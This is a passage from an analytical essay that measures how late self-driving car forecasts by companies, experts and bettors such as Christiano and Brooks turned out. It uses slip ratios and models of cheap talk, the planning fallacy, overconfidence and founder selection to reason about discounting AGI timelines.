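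Matthew Johnson-Roberson, co-founder of a delivery-robot company, described a similar split in 2019. "Robotaxis have been three years away for probably the last five years," he told CNN, as quoted in Mind Matters' *Expert*. He said technologists had meanwhile understood that the hard problems would take 10, 15 or 20 years. He said this after the early deadlines had begun to pass, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in 2014.

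### Consultancies and analysts

Consultancies have a stake in these forecasts because they sell advice and research to the industry, and a client who expects driverless cars soon has more reason to buy. Some of their forecasts also rely on the companies' forecasts. The accounting firm BDO built its 2018 average entirely from company predictions, so that average can't serve as a check on them.

The transport consultancy Fehr & Peers ran a Delphi panel in early 2018 that included some of its own staff. According to Fehr & Peers' *What do Leading Transportation Experts Say About AV Travel in 2050?*, the panel expected driverless vehicles to make up a larger share of the fleet in 2050 than other studies did, whose forecasts averaged about 60%. A high forecast would benefit a firm that helps clients plan for driverless cars, although one panel can't show that the firm's business influenced the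 result. Nobody will be able to check the forecast for decades.

### Paul Christiano's bets

Unlike survey respondents, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano stood to lose money if his forecast was wrong. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times, because everyone disagreed with him. Christiano (2023) conceded in a post on the forum LessWrong the month the bets fell due. The first service that might have met the standard, in Phoenix, had arrived only in 2022.

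Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast. In April 2016 he put the chance of driverless cars in ten cities at 60%. Almost everyone he talked to thought even 50% was too high, and the three people he consulted who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He thought they were overconfident, because seven years is a long time and people too readily assume that current limitations will last. By mid-2017 his estimate was 50 to 60%, and by 2018 it was below 50%.

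If the chance really had been 60%, each dollar he bet at even odds would have earned him 20 cents on average. He mainly wanted to put his position on record and wasn't trying to make much money. The bets are weaker evidence of what the people who took the other side believed, because anyone who put the chance below 50% had a reason to accept. Someone who thought it was 45% would have made the same bet as someone who thought it was 5%.

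In 2023 Christiano decided that 30 to 40% would have been a better estimate on the evidence he had in 2016. He thought he had given too little weight to the experts, whose consensus reflected obstacles that are hard to put into words. But he also argued that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and here 60% scores 0.36, 35% scores 0.12 and 10% scores 0.01. The lowest estimate always scores best when an event doesn't happen, so one missed deadline can't show that 10% was the right estimate.

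Christiano argued against 10% on the grounds that by 2023 the technology and regulation were mature enough for the timing to depend on chance events, such as the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing. Later events mostly support him, since a prediction that comes true a few years late probably wasn't far-fetched. Waymo was in five US cities at the start of 2026, and Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expected it to reach ten that year.

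When a reader asked about the next five years in the comments on his post, Christiano gave a median of 2.5 years until a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities, or 3.5 years if the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, as some of his bets required. He had raised both numbers within a minute of posting them, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable they were. The shorter estimate implied a date of about January 2026, which was slightly too early.

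Christiano also disputed the popular story that everyone had been wildly optimistic about driverless cars. He thought the evidence for it consisted of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. High valuations don't require much confidence, since an investor who sees a 10% chance of a $100 billion business could reasonably value it at $10 billion. Christiano didn't survey the field; he was recalling, several years later, people he happened to talk to. But his three practitioners, like the executives at the Bloomberg summit, were more cautious than their industry's announcements.

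### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his own dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2018) gave most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year. He put the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2022. Services in ten major cities would come no earlier than 2025, and in fifty of the hundred biggest no earlier than 2028. A driverless taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in its area would come no earlier than 2032. (His later tables print 2021 for the first service, which doesn't change any verdict.)

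A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. Brooks's prediction that fifty cities would get driverless taxis no earlier than 2028 will be correct even if they never get them. Someone who predicted "no earlier than next year" for every difficult technology would rarely be wrong. By January 2023 Brooks had marked 14 of his predictions about cars, AI and space as accurate and only one, about AI, as too pessimistic. That tally overstates his accuracy, though he partly corrected for this. He had predicted that the first motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021, and when nobody seemed to be working on one, he changed his verdict on that prediction to too optimistic.

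Deciding what counted as driverless was harder. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the public rides with no driver in the car in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, refused to count the service because Waymo still had remote overseers and wouldn't say whether each one watched more than one car. In 2022 he took three rides with Cruise in San Francisco and called the service "truly driverless". He withdrew that judgment in January 2024, after Cruise admitted that staff intervened a few percent of the time.

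That same month, the Los Angeles Times wrote that the authorities had vindicated the sceptics by ordering robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo provided four million rides in 2024. Brooks (2025) conceded that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032, and that it had come eight years early. Instead of marking his prediction wrong, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but rely on people behind the scenes. Reports suggested that Waymo's remote staff sent its cars advice every mile or two.

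Brooks has two objections to counting the service. One is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and often won't drop him at his door, which is fair because his prediction specified arbitrary locations. His objection to remote staff is less convincing. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) records that he had ruled out remote drivers as early as January 2019, so he didn't invent the rule to save his prediction. But Waymo's staff advise the cars and don't steer them, and in mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote operators when he judged his fifty-city prediction. If he applied that rule to his 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it as far too pessimistic, unless the awkward drop-offs still disqualified the service.

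Despite this, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Besides his reputation as a sceptic, he has a business interest, since he co-founded Robust AI, a robot company which he contrasts with Waymo because it has no remote operators. He also wouldn't let forecasters blame Covid for missed dates, because he thinks early forecasts fail by leaving too little room for the unexpected.

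### Comparing outsiders with companies

The experts predicted later dates than companies did at about the same time. In 2013 Nissan promised fully autonomous cars by 2020, and in 2014 executives at Jaguar Land Rover and Daimler named 2024 and 2025. Underwood's panel put full automation at 2030, five to ten years later. Some of that gap may come from different definitions, since the carmakers didn't necessarily mean a car that could go anywhere.

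Later dates weren't always more accurate. The panel expected cars to drive themselves safely on motorways by 2019, with robot taxis coming last, in about 2030. Waymo's taxis came first, carrying the public around a Phoenix suburb without drivers in 2020. At the end of 2025, its motorway rides near San Francisco were still limited to certain stretches and to customers who had signed up for them. Brooks reports that it pulled back from motorways in May 2026 after safety incidents. The panel was at least six years too early about motorways and arguably ten years too late about taxis. Its 2025 date for high automation, which allowed geographical limits, looks much better.

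Outsiders also disagreed more with one another. One of Underwood's panellists expected full automation in 2019, and another said it would never happen. Christiano wasn't selling driverless cars, yet he was more optimistic than the three people he consulted who worked on them. People with less at stake were inaccurate too, but they erred in both directions, while the companies' dates were almost all too early.

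Financial interest can't explain the whole gap, because most of Underwood's panel worked in or around the car industry and still gave later dates than its executives. Speaking in public may explain as much of the difference as having money at stake.

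## Deciding which predictions came true and measuring the delay

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in more than a dozen US cities, so we can measure how late many of the forecasts were. We first have to decide which event each forecast described. A promise of "self-driving cars by 2020" was roughly right if it meant driverless taxis in one suburb of Phoenix, but badly wrong if it meant a car that anyone could buy.

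### Six milestones

The table lists the main US events in rough order of difficulty. The loose dates include services with waiting lists or short hours, and companies that later gave up. The strict dates exclude these.

| Milestone | Loose date | Strict date |
|---|---|---|
| Public driverless rides in one city | October 2020 (Waymo, near Phoenix) | The same |
| A second city | 2022 (Cruise, San Francisco) | 2024 (Waymo, San Francisco) |
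| A second company with no monitor in the car | 2022 (Cruise) | September 2025 (Zoox, Las Vegas) |
| Ten metropolitan areas | 24 February 2026 (Waymo) | 14 October 2026 at the latest (Waymo) |
| Most rides on a network that began with human drivers | Not yet | Not yet |
| A privately owned car that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | Not yet |

The early rows are hard to judge mainly because of Cruise. In July 2023, commenters on Christiano's post, *Self-driving car bets*, argued about whether Cruise's cities should count. One commenter, who had access through a public waiting list, named eight cities, but in some of them Cruise had only announced a service or advertised jobs. Another could use Cruise in San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and only in half the city. GM then closed the business. Without Cruise, the second city is San Francisco, where Waymo launched in 2024, according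 to the electric-car site evmagz. Waymo therefore took about four years to go from its first city to its second, and about two more to reach its tenth.

Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when it let its first public riders into cars in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) and the Associated Press (2026) both give this date and total. Riders in the four new cities needed an invitation, though Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people from its Dallas list by the time it opened that service to everyone on 4 August, according to its *From the road* (2026). The same series reports that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on 14 October. If the six areas Waymo served before February were also open to everyone by then, it was operating in ten areas without invitations.

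Nobody has reached either of the last two milestones. Lyft sold its self-driving division years ago, and Waymo's rides are mostly on its own app, which never had human drivers to replace. Tesla says some private customers may get a Cybercab by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) says in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they won't be able to use it. The programmer Jeff Atwood has bet fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000, for charity, that Level 5 cars won't be commercially available in major cities by January 2030. Atwood announced the bet in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* on his blog, codinghorror.

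### Driverless services in late 2026

In October 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, said it was in 15 major US cities. Counts vary a little with the date and with how a city is defined. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reported 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities a day later.

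Waymo's fifteen-city service is concentrated in California and Phoenix. The fleet sizes in Herger's post, which come from Bloomberg, add up to at least 3,600 cars, about 2,600 of them in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, roughly 70% of Waymo's total. Waymo's overall total works out at about 71,000 rides a day, compared with the theoretical million a day in its 2018 announcement.

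The same regulator's data help test Brooks's objection that people behind the scenes keep the cars going. From July to September, Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California, or about once every 200 miles. Earlier reports described advice every mile or two, but the regulator's figure may leave out advice to cars that are still moving, so the two may not be comparable.

In February, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was "on track" for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. It was then providing over 400,000. Eight months later it had passed 500,000, so it would have to double its rides in the last few weeks of the year. In Hubbard's figures, September's record in California was only about 8% above April's peak. Mawakana will almost certainly miss that target, even though she had a working service, complete internal data and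 a horizon of ten months.

Tesla runs cars without monitors in eight places: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Official statistics treat Dallas and Fort Worth as one metropolitan area, so counting by metropolitan area gives seven. Some service areas are tiny. Tampa's covers 24 square miles, compared with Austin's 690. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car. In January 2026 Musk expected Tesla to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year, and that forecast is also about to fail.

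In October Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin. According to Electrek's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026), Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in their latest week, while Waymo averaged 406,000 a week there between April and June. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in those months, seven times Tesla's best week of 558,000. Mileage is also a poor measure of service, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that summer had no passenger aboard.

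Tesla announced in early December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether this included miles with a monitor in the car. The total probably did include them, because Tesla had driven only about 3.3 million miles without monitors by late October. Reaching 10 million without monitors six weeks later would have taken 1.1 million miles a week, twice its October record.

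Amazon's Zoox has carried the public in Las Vegas since September 2025 and started charging fares in August 2026. *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* (Browning, 2026) reports that the Chinese operator WeRide, Uber and a local fleet company together hold Spain's first national permit for a robotaxi service, in Madrid, and that Waymo plans to start driverless rides there in 2027. Baidu's old forecast about Chinese consumers isn't scored below because it would need a separate set of Chinese milestones.

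### Calculating the slip ratio

Marking forecasts as right or wrong loses a lot of information. The question *will driverless cars be commercially available in Las Vegas* (Barnett, 2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a deadline of May 2024, and the answer was no. Zoox opened in Las Vegas about 15 months after the deadline, but a yes-or-no score would have been the same if no driverless car had ever come.

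The slip ratio measures the size of the miss. It is the time an event took, divided by the time the forecast gave it:

slip ratio = (date of event − date of forecast) ÷ (date predicted − date of forecast)

The delay ratio is the time an event took divided by the time predicted for it, so a ratio of 1 means the event came on time. In September 2012, for example, Sergey Brin predicted that the public would be able to ride in Google's driverless cars within five years. They could from October 2020, eight years later, which gives a ratio of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. If an event hasn't happened yet, dividing the time elapsed so far by the time predicted gives a minimum ratio, which rises until the event happens.

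The table applies this to eight forecasts, with a cut-off of early December 2026. Where a speaker named only a year, the deadline is 31 December of that year, which slightly favours the speaker.

| Forecast | Years given | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google, 2012: the public can ride | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Palmer, Nissan, 2013: fully autonomous cars on sale | 7.3 | over 13.3 | over 1.8 |
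| Musk, Tesla, October 2015: a car capable of full autonomy | 3.0 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Christiano, early 2016: ten US cities | 7.4 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Ford, 2016: high-volume Level 4 car in service | 5.4 | over 10.3 | over 1.9 |
| Zimmer, Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides | 5.0 | over 10.2 | over 2.0 |
| Ammann, GM, 2017: ready for large-scale service | 2.1 | over 9.0 | over 4.3 |
| Musk, Tesla, April 2019: a million robotaxis | 1.7 | over 7.6 | over 4.5 |

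Some of these ratios depend on what counts as the predicted event. Musk's is 3.4 if "full autonomy" means Tesla's first rides without a monitor, in January 2026. That's a generous reading, since those rides involved a few cars in one city. If he meant a car that can go anywhere, the forecast is still unresolved and the ratio is over 3.7. His forecast of a million robotaxis needs no such judgment, because in early December Tesla had 1,958 registered in Texas, where most of its driverless service is.

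Christiano's ratio is about 1.4 whether the tenth city is dated to February, counting invitation-only service, or to October, excluding it. He bet at even odds, so July 2023 was roughly the middle of his range, not a date by which he was sure of success.

Whether a prediction came true also depends on who was supposed to fulfill it. Brooks's chart ties each date to the company that gave it, so Waymo's service doesn't count as fulfilling Ford's plan. But when Carlos Ghosn forecast in January 2013 that driverless cars would be ready by 2020, he didn't limit the forecast to Nissan. Waymo's cars near Phoenix arguably met it with two months to spare, for a ratio of about 1. Seven months after that forecast, Nissan announced its own plan to sell such cars by 2020, which it still hasn't done.

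The ratio makes the same delay look smaller when the forecast is longer. Brin and Christiano were late by similar amounts, 3 years and about 2.6, but Christiano's forecast covered a longer period. Someone who says "next year" and is also three years late gets a ratio of 4. The delay in years is therefore worth reporting beside the ratio.

### One monitor in Austin

Tesla's launch in Austin was either on time or very late, depending on whether rides with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat count as unsupervised. In late January 2025, Musk promised unsupervised rides by the end of June, about five months later. If the monitored rides count, the ratio of actual to predicted time is just under 1.

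The terms of *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, were written before the launch and required a Level 4 service with no safety driver present. The question resolved to "no" on 3 July.

Tesla began rides without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026 (Sriram, 2026, *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without safety monitors in Austin*). That was almost 12 months after the promise, a ratio of 2.4. Tesla's head of AI wrote that only "a few" of the cars were running without monitors at that point (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*). The whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them only in August 2026, which would make the ratio 3.7 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

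The fairest of these is 2.4. Musk said "unsupervised", so the monitored launch can't count, but he didn't say how many cars there would be, so the fleet didn't have to be large.

Outsiders also got Austin wrong, but they were too pessimistic. When the monitored service opened, the Morningstar analyst Seth Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that success would mean anyone in Austin could download the app and use a robotaxi, which Goldstein didn't expect until 2028. By November 2026, Tesla's driverless service there was running around the clock. Passengers still complained about long waits, but 2028 now looks too late.

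### Forecasts that are still waiting

Only two of the six companies in the table have a forecast that has come true. Scoring only those forecasts tends to understate the delay, because the forecasts that come true first are mostly the ones with the shortest delays. At the end of 2020, Brin's was the only company forecast in the table that had come true, and the typical ratio would have seemed to be 1.6. Musk's came true in January 2026 and raised the median to 2.5. If Lyft's ever comes true, the median may change again.

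With one forecast per company, using Musk's from October 2015 for Tesla, the ratios are 1.6 for Google, over 1.8 for Nissan, over 1.9 for Ford, over 2.0 for Lyft, 3.4 for Tesla and over 4.3 for GM. Dropping the four unresolved forecasts gives a median of 2.5. Treating them as if they came true this month gives an even lower median of about 2.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which keeps each unresolved case in the count for as long as anyone has observed it, and then removes it. It's easy enough to do by hand here:

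1. All six forecasts start out unfulfilled.
2. At a ratio of 1.6, Google's comes true. Five of the six remain, so the unfulfilled share is 5/6, or 83%.
3. Nissan, Ford and Lyft leave the count at 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. Nobody knows what happens to them after that, so the share stays at 83%.
4. At 3.4, only Tesla and GM are left in the count, and Tesla's comes true. That halves the share: 5/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or 42%.

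The median ratio is 3.4, the point at which the unfulfilled share first drops to half or less. Including Uber's forecast of a driverless fleet by 2030 wouldn't change this. Only about 74% of the forecast's time has passed, so it would drop out of the count at a ratio of 0.7, before any forecast came true.

Six cases are too few for much precision, and the median of 3.4 depends entirely on Tesla. If Musk's forecast is still unresolved because a few cars in Austin aren't full autonomy, the unfulfilled share never falls below 83% and the method gives no median. The method also assumes that forecasts that leave the count early would have come true at the same rate as those that stay. That's doubtful for a company that has stopped trying, as Lyft had by 2021. For the same reason, GM stays in the count until December 2026, even though it closed Cruise two years earlier. Giving up made the event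 less likely, so it would be odd to treat the outcome after 2024 as simply unknown.

Even without that assumption, the median ratio for these six forecasts can't end up below about 2, because the ratios for the unresolved forecasts can only rise.

### Thirty statements about one event

Adding the rest of Musk's forecasts would make the sample much bigger but wouldn't add much evidence about forecasters in general, because nearly all of them concern whether Tesla's cars can drive without supervision. They failed together for years, and one breakthrough would have made several of them come true together.

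Statisticians put a number on this with the effective sample size. For *n* forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r*, it is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and thirty forecasts count as thirty independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, they count as fewer than two, and if it is 0.9, they count as about 1.1 (30 ÷ 27.1). Nobody has measured *r* for Musk, but it must be high.

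The companies aren't independent either, because they needed much the same technology and each could see its rivals' dates. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the six companies count as about 1.7 independent cases. The record is good evidence about what happened to the driverless-car industry between 2012 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about company forecasts in general.

Repeated short forecasts also produce strange ratios. The table compares six of Musk's statements about autonomy with the same event, Tesla's first rides without a safety monitor on 22 January 2026.

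| Made | Date given | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | October 2018 | 3.4 |
| December 2015 | December 2017 | 5.0 |
| November 2018 | End of 2019 | 6.2 |
| July 2020 | End of 2020 | 11.5 |
| May 2023 | End of 2023 | 4.3 |
| September 2025 | End of 2025 | 1.2 |

The ratio soared in 2020 because Musk gave himself less than six months for an event that was more than five years away, and it fell in 2025 because the event was close. Neither shift reflects a change in his skill as a forecaster. According to TTNews (2026), he said repeatedly during 2025 that unsupervised rides would start before the end of the year. He missed by only 22 days, but anyone who predicts "this year" every year will eventually be right. The six ratios average 5.3, and applying that average would have been a bad correction for most of the forecasts, especially the last.

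For a series like this, it's more useful to track how fast the predicted date moves. Between October 2015 and September 2025, a little under ten years, Musk's date moved back by about seven years and three months. By his own account, then, the event got only about three months closer for each year that passed, instead of the full year closer it would have got if his date had stayed fixed.

### How late the forecasts were

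The best-documented company forecast of the first public rides has a slip ratio of 1.6, and Ghosn's has a ratio of about 1 if read generously. Companies' dates for their own driverless services slipped much more, with ratios of 3.4 for Tesla, over 1.9 for Ford and over 4.3 for GM. Lyft's forecast that most of its rides would be autonomous is already at just over 2 and shows no sign of coming true soon.

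The figures for cars sold to private buyers are the most misleading. Nissan's ratio is over 1.8, but the ratio so far is only 1.2 for Jaguar Land Rover's 2024 date and 1.1 for Daimler's 2025 date. These two ratios look good because the companies set their dates at least ten years ahead and the deadlines passed recently. Both will rise every year until somebody sells such a car.

With one forecast per company, the slip ratios range from about 1.6 to more than 4. The median is at least 2 and could well be 3 or more. The best single number for driverless-car companies is probably between 2 and 3.5, though some of these products may never arrive.

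People outside the companies did better, though not uniformly. Christiano's ratio is 1.4. The ratios for Underwood's panel are about 2 for safe motorway driving, about 1 for high automation if Waymo's limited motorway rides count, and about 0.4 for robot taxis if service in the Phoenix suburb counts.

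## Working out why a company's date is too early

Driverless-car companies took at least twice, and possibly three times, as long as they had forecast. We can't tell why from the record. An executive might exaggerate to please investors, sincerely underestimate the work, or be too sure of a single date. Executives may also be unusually optimistic, because less optimistic people don't start such companies. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they call for different corrections.

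### Exaggeration that costs nothing

The standard economic model of exaggeration comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the speaker can say anything without penalty.

In the simplest version, applied here to AI, the true speed of progress is a number *t* between 0 and 1. The listener doesn't know *t* and at first thinks every value equally likely, then settles on a belief after hearing the speaker. The listener wants that belief to equal *t*, but the speaker, who runs an AI company, wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias. The listener knows *b*, and each of them loses the square of the gap between the listener's actual belief and the one they wanted.

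Complete honesty can't last in this model. If the listener took every number at face value, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who knew the speed was 0.5 would say 0.6. If the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the speaker would say 0.7, so a fixed discount doesn't work on someone who knows about it and can exaggerate more.

Vague statements can survive, though. Suppose the speaker says only "slow" or "fast", depending on whether the speed is below or above a cut-off *c*. The listener's best guess is then the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after "slow" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "fast". A speaker exactly at the cut-off must have no preference between the two words, so the belief that speaker wants, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between those guesses:

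*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off between "slow" and "fast" is 0.3, and the listener estimates the speed at 0.15 after hearing "slow" and 0.65 after hearing "fast". A speaker who knows the speed is 0.2 wants the listener to estimate 0.3. "Slow" makes the estimate 0.15 too low and "fast" makes it 0.35 too high, so the speaker admits that progress is slow. "Fast" covers such a wide range of speeds that it would raise the estimate further than this mildly biased speaker wants.

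Under the general condition in *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017), three messages are possible only if the bias *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. The cut-off falls to zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the speaker would say "fast" whatever the speed, so the message carries no information.

Suppose a listener in late 2026 thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, with a speed of 1 meaning now and 0 meaning 20 years away. A bias of 0.1 means the executive wants people to expect AGI two years too soon. "Fast" then means within 14 years, with a best guess of seven, and "slow" means between 14 and 20 years, with a best guess of 17. If the executive wants people to expect AGI five or more years too soon, the listener learns nothing and should keep a best guess of ten years. Real executives name a year, but in this model an executive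 who says "2029" may be telling a careful listener only that AGI will come before the end of 2040.

This information is still useful. With a bias of 0.1, it cuts the listener's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. A listener who knows the bias allows for it, and so isn't too optimistic on average. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the professor stresses that the speaker in this equilibrium isn't lying, since "fast" is true whenever the speaker says it.

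The same model always allows another outcome, in which the speaker keeps repeating one message and the listener ignores it. Musk's annual forecasts of full autonomy "this year" or next came close to that.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the listener knows the speaker's bias. An investment fund might have a fair idea of what a chief executive gains from an early date, but most people who read the forecast in a newspaper don't, and they can be misled. Lying can also have consequences for the speaker, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds to the model. For companies, those consequences may be minor. Duke University's *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives managers' earnings forecasts as an example, because US "safe harbor" rules limit their liability for forecasts that turn out wrong.

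### Underestimating the work

People give dates that are too early even when they have nothing to sell. The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested for it in Canadian university students. The table gives their average results, with slip ratios calculated from those averages.

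| Task | Days predicted | Days taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| Schoolwork planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

In the thesis study, an interviewer phoned 37 students who were close to finishing, and the course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in. Fewer than a third of the students met their own date. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, a week less than they actually took. Four students still hadn't finished two semesters later. The averages leave them out, so the true ratio is higher than 1.6, just as dropping unresolved forecasts makes the car companies look better.

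The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than making them to impress the researchers. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told some students in the second study that its purpose was to see how accurate their predictions were, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students in that study were 74% certain of finishing their schoolwork by the time they predicted, but they finished 37% of it by then.

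The predictions were still informative. In the thesis study, the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect, so students who predicted longer times tended to take longer. When a forecaster's dates are too early but still informative in this way, it makes sense to move them later. Students' predictions were a much weaker guide for the week's schoolwork, where the correlation was only 0.36, and for the other tasks, where it was 0.48.

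Buehler and colleagues also asked students to think aloud while predicting. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would get the work done, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. When students in the computer study finished late, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that task. People who explain delays this way can be late repeatedly and still expect to be on time. Brooks's refusal to let forecasters blame Covid for missed dates sensibly guards against this.

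In the computer study, students who were asked to describe how close to deadlines they usually finished then predicted almost as optimistically as students who hadn't been asked. Another group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. But their individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, early or late, compared with 1.8 in the group that got no reminder, because the exercise had replaced some optimistic errors with pessimistic ones. Multiplying every company's date by a slip ratio would probably do the same. It could make the dates right on average while leaving a large error in each one.

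Outsiders made the opposite mistake. When other students predicted how long someone else would take to finish the computer assignment, they guessed 8.5 days on average, but the actual figure was 6.8. They paid more attention to past delays and possible obstacles than the students doing the work did, and gave them too much weight.

None of these ratios should be applied directly to AGI, because nobody has built AGI, whereas the students had written essays before. Buehler and colleagues note that new technologies often prove harder than their advocates expect, and that the sponsors of big public projects may understate the time on purpose to win approval. Either could help explain why the ratios for driverless cars are higher than the students'.

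### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster can also be right about the most likely date but far too sure of it. The best evidence about executives comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013). Every quarter from 2001 to 2011, the researchers asked US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time.

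The actual return fell inside the executives' range in 36% of more than 13,000 forecasts. Their ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, compared with 42.2 points for a range based on returns since 1950. Even in the calm markets of 2003 to 2006, only 59% of returns fell inside the range. The executives' central forecasts also had no detectable power to predict returns.

Results fell below the forecast range 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time, which is a sign of overconfidence rather than optimism. Lowering every forecast would have fixed some misses and created others, so the right correction is to widen the range.

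Hassabis's latest forecast puts AGI between October 2028 and October 2029. He gave no probability, but suppose he was 80% sure. The finance executives' ranges would have had to be 2.9 times as wide to match history. Widening Hassabis's window by the same factor, without moving its centre, gives November 2027 to September 2030. Someone who thinks he is only overconfident should therefore find AGI more likely in early 2028, as well as in 2030, than his forecast implies.

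Overconfidence can still produce early dates, because a project can run decades late but can't finish early by more than its planned length. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of taking three years, a 30% chance of taking five and a 20% chance of taking twelve. The average is 5.4 years. A forecaster who considers only the most likely case will predict three, and across many such projects the average slip ratio will be 1.8.

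The finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, which they might have been expected to predict better than share prices. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, found that they widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges were still too narrow.

### Optimists who start companies

Someone who expects AGI in thirty years is unlikely to start a company to build it now, so founders' dates can skew early even if the field as a whole is right.

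Suppose AGI is 12 years away, and 100 researchers each make an honest estimate using unbiased methods. Ten say 4 years, twenty say 8, forty say 12, twenty say 16 and ten say 20, for an average of 12. Starting a company only makes sense to those who expect AGI within eight years, because investors won't wait longer. The thirty who qualify give an average of 6.7 years, which is a slip ratio of 1.8. If investors then fund all ten of the four-year founders but only ten of the twenty eight-year founders, the average drops to 6 years and the ratio rises to 2.

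Agreement among such founders is weak evidence, because researchers who disagreed never became founders. It would be better to find out what the other seventy think before treating a consensus among companies as a consensus in the field.

The bias also shrinks as the event gets closer. If AGI were really 6 years away and everyone's estimate were half as long, 90 of the 100 researchers would expect it within eight years. Their average estimate would be 5.6 years, for a ratio of about 1.1. A correction based on founders in 2016 could therefore be much too large for founders who started when AGI was close. But adjusting for this requires some idea of how close AGI is, which is what the listener is trying to find out.

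Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues that people who choose whatever they think is most likely to succeed will overrate their choice more often than they underrate it. This can happen even if they are perfectly rational, as long as they started out with different beliefs.

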